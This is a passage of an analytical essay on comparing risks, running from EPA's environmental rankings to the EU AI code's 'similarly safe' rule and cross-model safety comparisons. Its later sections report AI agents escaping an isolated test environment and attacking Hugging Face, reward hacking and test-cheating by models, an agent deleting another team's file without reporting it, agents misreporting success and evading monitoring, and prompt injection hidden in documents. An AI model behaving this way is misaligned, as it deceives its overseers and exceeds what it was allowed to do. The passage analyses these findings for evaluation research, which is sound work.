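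Several of the cancer group's rankings depended on how it defined its categories. It ranked "criteria" pollutants, EPA's term for six common pollutants including ozone, lead and soot, only 22nd. It had counted cancer-causing particles and vapors as toxic air pollutants, even though EPA controlled them through its rules on criteria pollutants. If the group had counted these particles and vapors as criteria pollutants, that category would have ranked considerably higher. Radiation would also have ranked higher if the group had included medical X-rays and natural background radiation.

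Drinking water ranked below abandoned waste sites even though most of the danger from the sites came from drinking polluted groundwater. The group estimated the drinking water risk from contaminants found in public water supplies, and the waste site risk by extrapolating from a few dozen sites. If it had counted all cancers from polluted groundwater as a drinking water problem, drinking water would have looked worse.

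The same effect can occur in a list of AI hazards. "Misuse" might rank above "loss of control" as a single item, but if the organizers split it into cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, each of those might rank below. Comparing two AI systems is easier because they are already separate things. But the assessors still have to decide which harms to count, and a list with ten tests for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons may make the system that is worse at hacking look safer.

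### Thirty-nine later rankings

By 2001, all ten of EPA's regional offices and more than 30 states and local governments had completed their own rankings. *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (Konisky, 2001) combined 39 rankings of human health risks from 36 projects. There were more rankings than projects because three projects, including *Unfinished Business*, had ranked cancer and other health effects separately.

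No two projects ranked exactly the same list of problems. Some lists included local problems, such as valley fever (an infection) in Arizona and cattle feedlots in Minnesota. Projects also defined problems differently, with EPA dividing outdoor air pollution into three problems and Vermont treating it as one. To compare the projects, Konisky merged their problems into broad categories and reduced every ranking to high, medium or low. If a project had numbered its problems, Konisky counted the top third as high and the bottom third as low.

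A merged category could contain problems with different ranks, so Konisky tried two rules. One gave the category the highest rank of any problem in it, and the other gave it the average. Under each rule, Konisky calculated how often a category ranked high, and also its average score, with 3 points for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low. Konisky then added up each category's position on the four resulting lists to get a final order:

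1. Indoor air pollution
2. Outdoor air pollution
3. Lead
4. Food quality
5. Pesticides
6. Loss of the ozone layer

Indoor air came first on all four lists. Outdoor air came second on three and fourth on the list for which Konisky averaged the ranks inside each category and then scored the results. Projects had split outdoor air into parts more often than they had split any other problem. Usually at least one part ranked high, but others ranked much lower and pulled the average down. Surface water pollution was near the bottom of the table, ranking from 10th to 13th depending on the calculation.

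The broad categories also make agreement more likely. Two projects that both ranked indoor air high would count as agreeing, even if one did so because of radon and the other because of tobacco smoke. Konisky acknowledges that a different level of grouping would produce "markedly different results", but many projects used headings too broad to allow a finer comparison.

The 39 rankings were not independent, so their agreement on indoor air is weaker evidence that officials with the available data reach the same conclusion. Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, reports that *Unfinished Business* served as the model for many later projects, including most of those by EPA's regional offices. In 1993, EPA also published a guidebook that many organizers used as a starting point. EPA itself produced twelve of the 39 rankings, ten through its regional offices and two in *Unfinished Business*.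 Konisky noted that the combined list closely resembled the original cancer ranking, which is less surprising because that ranking is one of the 39 and was a model for many of the others.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra rankings. If *n* judgments are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent judgments:

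> *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 39 rankings and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 1.95, so the 39 projects would be worth about as much as two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about eight. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and the formula is only a rough guide because the rankings are orders, not averages of measurements.

Some evidence suggests that the projects did not merely copy one another's fears. Indoor air was not a popular worry in the 1980s and was largely outside EPA's usual powers, so neither public pressure nor the agency's interest in its own programs explains indoor air's high rank. The radon estimates also came from studies of people, so they did not require extrapolating from animals. The top of the list may therefore be right, but the agreement among projects supports it much less than it seems to, because a mistake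 in EPA's original assessments could have reached many of them.

Disagreement between the projects would also be hard to interpret. Radon varies with the local rock and air pollution with traffic, so two states could rank the problems differently and both be right. Citing an international comparison of risk rankings by Morgenstern, Shih and Sessions (2000), Konisky also warns that organizers sometimes included a problem because it was politically prominent, or left one out because another agency was responsible for it. So a problem's absence from a list doesn't mean the judges considered it safe.

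### Ranking risks at a fictitious school

Testing whether rankings are reliable requires different people to rank the same risks with the same information. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, point out that most earlier rankings had used widely varying categories, and that nobody had assessed whether their results were valid or reproducible. They developed a standard method and a fictitious middle school on which to try it, where students faced various health and safety risks. Participants received a chart that ranked 22 risks separately on each attribute.

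Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked risks at the school individually and in groups. They used two procedures. In the holistic procedure, a person considers each risk as a whole and puts the risks in order. In the multiattribute procedure, a person says how much attributes such as the number of deaths or how well scientists understand the risk matter, and the order is calculated from those weights.

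The table shows how such a calculation works for two dangers, with invented scores out of 100. A higher score is worse.

| Danger | Expected deaths | Poor understanding | Total if deaths count for 60% | Total if deaths count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crashes | 90 | 10 | 58 | 42 |
| Power-line magnetic fields | 20 | 90 | 48 | 62 |

Someone who gives deaths 60% of the weight ranks bus crashes above the magnetic fields, and someone who gives them 40% reverses the order, even if the two agree about every fact. But if a third danger scored 95 on both attributes, both people would rank it first. People with different values can therefore produce similar rankings when some risks are worse in nearly every respect.

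Morgan and colleagues found that the two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings, for both individuals and groups. Different people and different groups also produced similar rankings, even though participants sometimes disagreed about how much each attribute mattered. Most participants were satisfied with their group's decisions. The procedures were less consistent, and people agreed less, for a set of risks that Morgan and colleagues call high-variance. The reliability of a ranking therefore depends on the risks being ranked as well as the method, and a researcher who happens to choose risks that are easy to rank will overestimate the method's reliability.

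These results are better evidence than the agreement among state governments, because the researchers controlled the list and the information. They still show only reliability in the sense used here. Morgan and colleagues describe the match between procedures as evidence that both capture an underlying idea of riskiness, and it suggests that people were expressing stable opinions. But both procedures used the same descriptions of the school's risks, including numbers of expected deaths that somebody would first have to estimate in a real school. If one of those numbers had been wrong, the two rankings could have matched perfectly and both been wrong.

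*Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports that in a repeat in China, the holistic and multiattribute rankings were again consistent and the participants were satisfied with them. The researchers had wondered whether Chinese participants would defer more to technical experts or be more skeptical of public involvement in policy. They found hints of cultural differences, but none substantially affected how well the method worked.

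Agreement in the Chinese study also increased during the exercise. The participants may have learned from each other's reasons, or they may have just moved toward the opinions they heard. Increased agreement isn't enough to tell which happened. When students bid against each other over an unpleasant noise, for example, their groups settled on prices that depended on an arbitrary starting number. It would be better evidence of learning if separate groups that had not heard each other's arguments moved toward the same ranking.

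Researchers have also tried the method on more varied dangers. *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), a RAND dissertation, found enough consistency and agreement to recommend the method for homeland security. However, *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* explains that officials in that field wanted to know more than the order of the risks.

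### Should the worst problem come first?

In 1990, Reilly used the Board's report to start a national debate about environmental priorities. EPA Journal (1991) devoted an issue to it, which covered, among other questions, whether the science was good enough. Critics and supporters met in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992. Their arguments appeared two years later in *Worst Things First?*, a book edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding.

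The critics complained that a ranking presents value choices as scientific results. The Board itself asked, for example, whether a risk to old people is more or less serious than one to infants, and whether cancer is worse than damage to the ability to have children. Suppose one pollutant kills 1,000 elderly people a year, who would each have lived another five years, and another kills 100 infants, who would each have lived another 75. The first causes ten times as many deaths, but the second takes away more years of life (7,500 compared with 5,000). An official who ranks the two by deaths has made a moral choice.

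Supporters mostly accepted the point and proposed making the values explicit. The Board had already written that subjective values always will, and should, influence such rankings. Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* describes how state governments made their projects more democratic and were more honest about the method's limits. Kadvany's *From Comparative Risk to Decision Analysis* (1995) recommended formal methods that show what each party cares about and help the parties find other options.

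Being open about values is a good answer to the complaint. But when citizens and officials discuss both facts and priorities before settling on a ranking, their agreement may reflect a fair compromise without showing that they got the facts right. A better procedure would record separately how many people each danger is likely to harm and how much the participants mind each kind of harm. Scientists could then correct the estimates of harm without reopening the discussion of values.

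Critics also objected that the results depended on EPA's categories. Supporters had no complete reply, and the Board agreed with much of the objection. Clearer categories can prevent double counting and stop organizers from comparing a pollutant with a group of people. But John Graham and James Hammitt, two analysts cited by Konisky, concluded that there is no single right way to group risks for a ranking. The best available check is to regroup the list in several reasonable ways and see which results stay the same. In Konisky's analysis, indoor air ranked first under every rule, but Konisky tried only one set of categories.

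Some critics objected to choosing between pollutants at all. *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, reports their argument that ranking risks presumes some pollution is acceptable, whereas the public had decided that pollution is undesirable. They wanted EPA to make preventing pollution its main criterion. The Board also recommended prevention as the preferred way to reduce risk, so the two sides were closer than the debate suggests. An agency that wants to prevent all pollution still has to decide which pollution to tackle first. But the critics were right that a ranking can't show whether the safest item on the list is safe enough.

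The objection about cost is more damaging to the slogan "worst things first". Suppose EPA has $10 million to spend. Problem A causes 10,000 cancers a year, and the money would prevent 1% of them. Problem B causes 500, and the money would prevent half. Spending the money on A would prevent 100 cancers and spending it on B would prevent 250, even though A is 20 times as large. If EPA followed a perfect ranking of the two risks, it would therefore spend the money on the problem where it prevents fewer cancers.

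Morgenstern had conceded in 1987 that the project could not set priorities on its own, but argued that it could still guide spending, because the first measures against any problem are usually the cheapest and most effective. If EPA had hardly begun to deal with a large risk, such as radon, research and public information were probably good investments there, while further spending on a small risk that already had a large program was likely to achieve less. This is a sensible guess about costs, but Morgenstern admitted that nobody had done the analysis to support it. The Board's first recommendation was therefore that EPA should look for "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which requires comparing remedies as well as risks.

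## Where do AI developers and regulators already argue from comparison?

The EPA ranked dozens of problems against each other, but AI developers and regulators more often compare one AI system with one baseline. They disagree about which baseline to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. The claim that a model is "no more dangerous" means something different for each baseline and requires different evidence.

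Older industries make the same kind of argument with better-known baselines. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation named with a French acronym for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. The principle applies to the system as a whole, so a new train could be less safe in one respect if it were safer in others.

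### Four baselines

A developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to test, because the developer has full access to both models. AISI made such a comparison in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers should run the same tests on both models and put equal effort into getting the best performance from each. Reusing the older model's original scores would overstate the new model's gains, because prompting methods and tools improve over time.

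A company that uses a rival's model as the baseline needs evidence about a product it can't fully inspect. OpenAI, for example, has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as OpenAI believes, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little to the total risk.

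Organizations that hand human work to an AI system can use the old process as the baseline. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids for public contracts. Ideally, both processes would judge the same bids and somebody would later find out which judgments were right, but usually nobody does.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares risk with and without large language models. Its analysts first use historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice to estimate each step of a scenario, such as a cyberattack, as if nobody had a large language model. They then estimate how much the models add to the risk. To test whether their reviewers were paying attention, they gave a cybersecurity expert some falsified estimates, and the expert argued that three of them were wrong. This is encouraging,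 but an expert who can spot a false estimate may still be unable to choose between two plausible ones.

This baseline depends on absolute estimates, although some of the errors cancel. Suppose analysts estimate that 20 groups a year attempt an attack, and that 1% succeed without AI and 3% with it. The marginal risk is then 0.4 successful attacks a year. If only two groups a year actually try, AI still triples the risk, but the marginal risk is 0.04, so the analysts' figure is ten times too high. For loss of control, the comparison doesn't help, because the risk is zero in a world without AI and the marginal risk therefore equals the total risk.

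### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the European Union

The European Union lets companies use a relative safety case to avoid some of their duties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*, the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

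Before releasing a model, a company that signs the code must normally identify the severe risks the model might pose, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and start again. It can skip some of this work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company must establish this separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for a reduced assessment of cyberattack risk but not of biological weapons risk.

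The reference model must normally have completed the full four-step process and been found to have acceptable risks, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it. The company must also know the reference model well. The code assumes this if the company built the model or has everything needed to assess it fully, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

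The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

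*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, Opus can serve as the reference for Sonnet.

| Duty the company escapes | Condition |
|---|---|
| Having independent experts test the model as part of the full assessment | Similarly safe for the risk in question |
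| Giving independent evaluators free access to the model after release | Similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Updating its report to the AI Office at least every six months | Similarly safe for every risk identified |
| Publishing a summary of the report on the model | The model is similarly safe |
| Publishing a summary of its general safety framework | All its models are similarly safe |

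The company must still identify and analyze the risks, run its own tests, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model stops qualifying as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This is stronger than claiming only that one model is no worse than another, because the company must normally have judged the reference model's own risk acceptable. But the code makes an exception for models that were already on the market when it appeared. A company that knows one of these models well enough can use it as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the code. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. The exception matters less each year as new models surpass the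 old ones.

The test also relies heavily on the assumption that less capable models are safer. That is reasonable for advice on weapons, which a model can't give without knowledge of the subject. It is less reasonable for loss of control, since a model could score lower than its reference and still be more inclined to deceive its operators. The third condition covers such tendencies, but only if the company knows about the difference or has grounds to suspect it. Companies must allow a wider safety margin when they lack information, which reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of not looking for such differences.

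The exemption removes independent testers, who would be well placed to notice a mistaken comparison. The AI Office can still read the company's justification, but the company doesn't have to publish even a summary.

Another rule in the chapter exempts a model from all the code's security requirements if it is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download. The requirements are meant to prevent theft and leaks, and a thief has little reason to steal a model when a more capable one is free. The comparison makes sense even if both models are dangerous, and the rule doesn't require anyone to show that the downloadable model is safe.

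### Safeguards that depend on rivals

By October 2025, 13 organizations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their AI models. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table shows the position at that time.

| Company | Comparison | Effect |
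|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, so "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | Might lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Could adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind | The model's abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | May adjust its recommended security level |
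| Meta | A catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | Only then does the model count as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | "Marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including downloadable models | Helps decide how dangerous the model is |
| Amazon | "Material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Helps decide whether the model is over the threshold |

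Anthropic's clause had grown broader. Its original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. The October 2024 version dropped the emergency requirement. Anthropic did promise that, if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

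OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally barred the company from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capability until it had sufficiently minimized the risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that before relaxing its usual requirements because of a rival, OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Only the judgment about overall risk limits how much danger OpenAI could add, and the company did not say how large an increase would be "meaningful".

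Meta, Microsoft and Amazon built the comparison into their definitions of a dangerous model, so they did not need a clause about lowering safeguards. Taken literally, Meta's definition means that if two companies released models that could each help a terrorist carry out the same attack, neither would count as a critical risk, because the attack could still happen with the other model. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

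GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic released a substantially different version of its policy on February 24, 2026, mainly because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

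Anthropic's new policy also requires regular risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes their main aim as candor about the overall risk, even when a model poses a real danger but adds little to the danger that already exists. Such reports include information that an estimate of marginal risk leaves out, because a company could truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing to the danger when the danger is already very high.

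### Replacing a human reviewer

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have tried to make comparisons with existing processes more rigorous. Their templates for safety cases include a "comparative argument" for showing that a system behaves no worse than a baseline on defined aspects of safety. One example is showing, with 95% confidence, that a system's misclassification rate is no higher than a human's. They distinguish this from a "comparison-based argument", in which a system is considered safe because it is similar to another system that is safe. The EU's rule resembles the comparison-based argument because it depends on the reference model being safe and the two models being alike.

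Under the template for cases with no known right answers, developers should report scores for the old and new systems, show that both faced the same tasks under the same conditions, and justify their choice of baseline. They should also choose a margin, δ, and show with a stated level of confidence that the new system is worse by no more than δ. For example, if human reviewers made errors in 3% of cases and δ were one percentage point, developers would have to show that the AI system's error rate was unlikely to be above 4%.

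Lee and colleagues apply the template to the government pilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the AI reviewer. Pairs of reviewers assessed 200 synthetic bids. Average inconsistency was 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the AI model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one on the relevant measures, and that organizations can safely adopt it.

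The figures only weakly support that conclusion. If they are shares of bids, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid out of 200, which is practically a tie. Lee and colleagues add that 2.8% is below an acceptance limit of 5%, with 95% confidence. But they apply this limit to the new process's inconsistency, while the template requires a limit on the difference between the two processes. An AI reviewer with 4.9% inconsistency would pass, although it would be over 60% more inconsistent than the humans. The stated confidence is also doubtful if the figures are shares of bids, because a result of 2.8% in a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate slightly above 5%.

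The template draws on an earlier CSIRO method. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the right answers. Sometimes the answers are unknowable. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done on bail. Answers may also take years to emerge or cost too much to find, and some organizations don't want to collect data on how well their reviewers perform.

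MARIA uses three kinds of measures instead of right answers. Predictability is how consistent a system's answers are. Evaluators give the system the same input many times, reword or reorder the input, and check whether the system becomes less certain as the input becomes more ambiguous. Capability includes scores on standard tests, success at the task, speed and cost. Interaction dominance is how well a system does against another in games that a computer can score. In a persuasion duel, for example, a system gains points by changing its opponent's beliefs and loses points by changing its own without justification.

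Chen and colleagues treat capability inconsistently. They say that a more capable system could do more harm if nobody controls it, but when they combine the measures, a higher capability score counts in the system's favor. Under the EU's code, by contrast, a model can lose its exemption because of a higher score. Rewarding capability makes sense for a system that reviews documents, where incompetence is a large part of the danger, but it would be a serious mistake when comparing how much two models could help someone make a biological weapon.

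Evaluators who use MARIA may declare one system better only if it is no worse on any dimension they selected and strictly better on at least one. Otherwise they must call the two incomparable and say what further tests could show which is better. This is stricter than GAMAB, which lets a gain in one area make up for a loss in another, but it means evaluators don't have to decide how much privacy a gain in fairness is worth. It also means many comparisons will have no winner. If two systems were equally good and chance decided each dimension independently, one system would win on all of three dimensions a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues list nine kinds of risk, including security, fairness and cost, and one system would win on all nine only once in 256 comparisons.

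How strict the rule is also depends on which dimensions are listed. An organization whose AI system was worse on security could make it rank first by leaving security out, much as a problem's rank on EPA's list depended on the headings.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on a process much like the one in the government pilot. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third person steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The researchers replaced one of the two reviewers with an AI model. They had applications scored ten times under identical conditions and also tried reworded and reordered versions.

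Human and AI reviewers both gave stable scores when they repeated the task, but one kind of reviewer scored systematically higher than the other. The AI model was slightly more sensitive to changes in wording. It agreed with human reviewers only moderately, and generally less than they agreed with each other. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly less inconsistency with an AI reviewer. Chen and colleagues also saw mild shifts in scores that might favor large suppliers, and new risks such as prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the AI model in a document. The new process was faster, though.

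The case study covered only the first two of the method's four phases, so Chen and colleagues never applied their rule for choosing a winner. If they had applied it to both speed and security, the two processes would have been incomparable.

### Is the old process safe, and is a consistent one safer?

Chen and colleagues assume that the risk of the existing process is tolerable. They concede that people usually accept such a process because it has not failed badly or has no better alternative, and that it may be systematically biased. Suppose two human reviewers regularly miss the same kind of fraud. An AI reviewer that misses it equally often would be no worse, and the comparison would not show that fraud was common.

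They also assume that the AI system brings no new kind of risk that would overwhelm the existing safeguards. An assessment should test this assumption, especially since their case study found new security risks. Human reviewers in different offices make different mistakes, while a single AI model may make the same mistake in every office that uses it. A supplier who found a hidden instruction that worked on the model could put it in every bid.

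MARIA's use of predictability also assumes that a more consistent system is less risky, which is only partly right. If a reviewer gives opposite verdicts on 10% of bids when asked to judge them again, one of the two verdicts on each of those bids must be wrong, so at least 5% of all the verdicts are wrong. But a perfectly consistent reviewer can also make errors, for example by approving every bid.

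Agreement between two reviewers can be misleading. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts or rejects 10% of bids, and a third person settles any disagreement. If their mistakes are independent, the two will disagree on about 18% of bids and make the same mistake on only 1%. If one reviewer is an AI that makes exactly the same mistakes as the human reviewer, they will never disagree, and 10% of bids, ten times as many as before, will get a wrong verdict that no third person examines.

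Chen and colleagues recognize part of this problem, warning that measures of agreement may be invalid if one system has learned from the other's data. The team in the government pilot deliberately did not train its AI model on past bids. But GPT-4o had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, so it could easily overrate a polished but empty proposal, as a human reviewer might.

Evaluators could check whether reviewers make the same mistakes by planting known errors. Because the bids in the pilot were synthetic, the team could have put an impossible price or a false reference into some of them, much as the risk modelers planted false estimates, and counted how many of these errors both reviewers in each pair missed.

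## Can anyone tell which of two AI designs is safer?

An organization choosing between a human reviewer and an AI one can give both the same bids to review. People choosing between AI designs can sometimes make a better comparison than that, but sometimes they have nothing to test. When an engineer adds one restriction to a model, the old and new versions share most of their unknowns. Models from two companies share fewer, though testers can still give them the same tasks. If nobody has built a kind of system yet, people have to rely mostly on arguments about how safe it would be.

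### Adding a restriction to one model

Suppose a company can let a model run commands on its own or require a person to approve each one. Even if the company has no idea how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, it can tell that the version with approval is no more dangerous, as long as nothing else changes. The model is the same in both versions, and any harmful command that a person might approve would also run without approval. Keynes thought this kind of comparison was possible.

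Adding a safeguard often leads to other changes. Suppose a company's staff must approve each command its AI model issues, and they catch 90% of the harmful ones, which makes each command ten times safer. If the company then feels safe enough to let the model issue 20 times as many commands on its most sensitive systems, the expected harm doubles.

The restriction can also fail. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The judgment that isolated agents are safer than connected ones may be right, but it did not apply to these agents because they were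 not actually isolated.

Contact between agents strongly affects reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

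In some of these experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, so the label must have caused the difference. The results also show that a comparison made in one setting may not hold in another. If a company tests two models working alone and picks the one that cheats less, that model could still cheat more than the other in a team if it is quicker to copy others.

Telling a model not to cheat is a much weaker restriction than cutting off its internet access. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating, the second told the models to solve the task legitimately, and the harshest listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Because the models and tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence that the instructions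 reduced cheating on average.

The experiment is weaker evidence about any single model. Kouremetis reports that the instructions *increased* cheating in four models, but the 1,518 runs work out to one for each combination of model, task and set of instructions, so each model had only 23 runs under each set. If a model's true cheating rate were 10% under two sets of instructions, it would still appear to cheat more under the second in about 40% of such comparisons. Some or all of the four increases may therefore be due to chance. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web for answers toward probing the systems that ran the test. If probing those systems is more dangerous than looking up an answer, the drop in cheating overstates the gain in safety.

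### Different models on the same tests

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models from different developers cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

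Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance can't plausibly explain a nearly eightyfold gap, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, is just outside that range, but its own rate is also uncertain, so it is not firmly established which of the two cheats less often. The companies can't be neatly ranked either, because Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%.

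Whether one model is "safer" than another depends on whether different tests put them in the same order. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. Three of the newest models have published results on all three tests:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
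| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The order is the same in every column. If the tests were unrelated, the orders would match by chance one time in 36. But the two weapons tests use similar attacks, and two of the three models come from the same company, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike the order, the ratios vary widely between tests. Gemini 4 Neon did ten times worse than GPT-6.2 Astra on cheating, four times worse on chemical weapons and twice as badly on biological ones.

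The order is different on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting them, according to Faisal. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, VentureBeat advised businesses to compare suppliers because the models failed on different measures. A buyer can choose a model for a particular job without deciding which model is safer overall. Resistance to hidden instructions may matter most for an agent that reads email from strangers, while a low rate of cheating may matter more for one that works unsupervised on a company's own code.

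Even when many tests agree on which model is safer, they may not be measuring safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with general ability across dozens of models. Two such benchmarks would rank models in much the same order because both partly measure general ability, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either one measures safety.

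The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of complying with each attempt to get dangerous help. Another complies every time with a fixed 5% of dangerous requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, the first model looks safer. With 50 attempts per request, attackers would succeed on about 64% of requests to the first model and still only 5% of those to the second. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold against an attacker who keeps trying.

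Different testers can also rank models differently. AISI ran several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often they tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is unlikely to be due to chance. The rates for the three OpenAI models are too close to rank those models with confidence.

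The news site Forkast reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had previously evaluated. AISI found a slightly higher rate for GPT-5.4 than for Sol, though the difference may be due to chance. The two results conflict only if METR had also tested GPT-5.4. The groups also measured different behavior, with AISI counting any shortcut outside a task's scope or against its rules and METR looking for models that improved their results by exploiting faults in the test.

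Models with equal cheating rates can also behave differently. In AISI's tests, as The Decoder describes them, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the limits of their test environment. Counting each as one case of cheating treats them as equally bad, and that choice can change a ranking, just as the headings on EPA's list did. AISI also concluded that training methods strongly affect cheating, "and not just raw capability", which is another reason to doubt the EU code's assumption that less capable models are safer.

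These rates are harder to interpret outside a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These figures can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's because the definitions and tasks differ. Ranking models by their behavior in real use could also mislead, because people may give the hardest jobs to the models they trust most, which would give those models more opportunities to misbehave.

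### How test errors fail to cancel

Giving two models identical tasks does not guarantee that the test errs equally for both.

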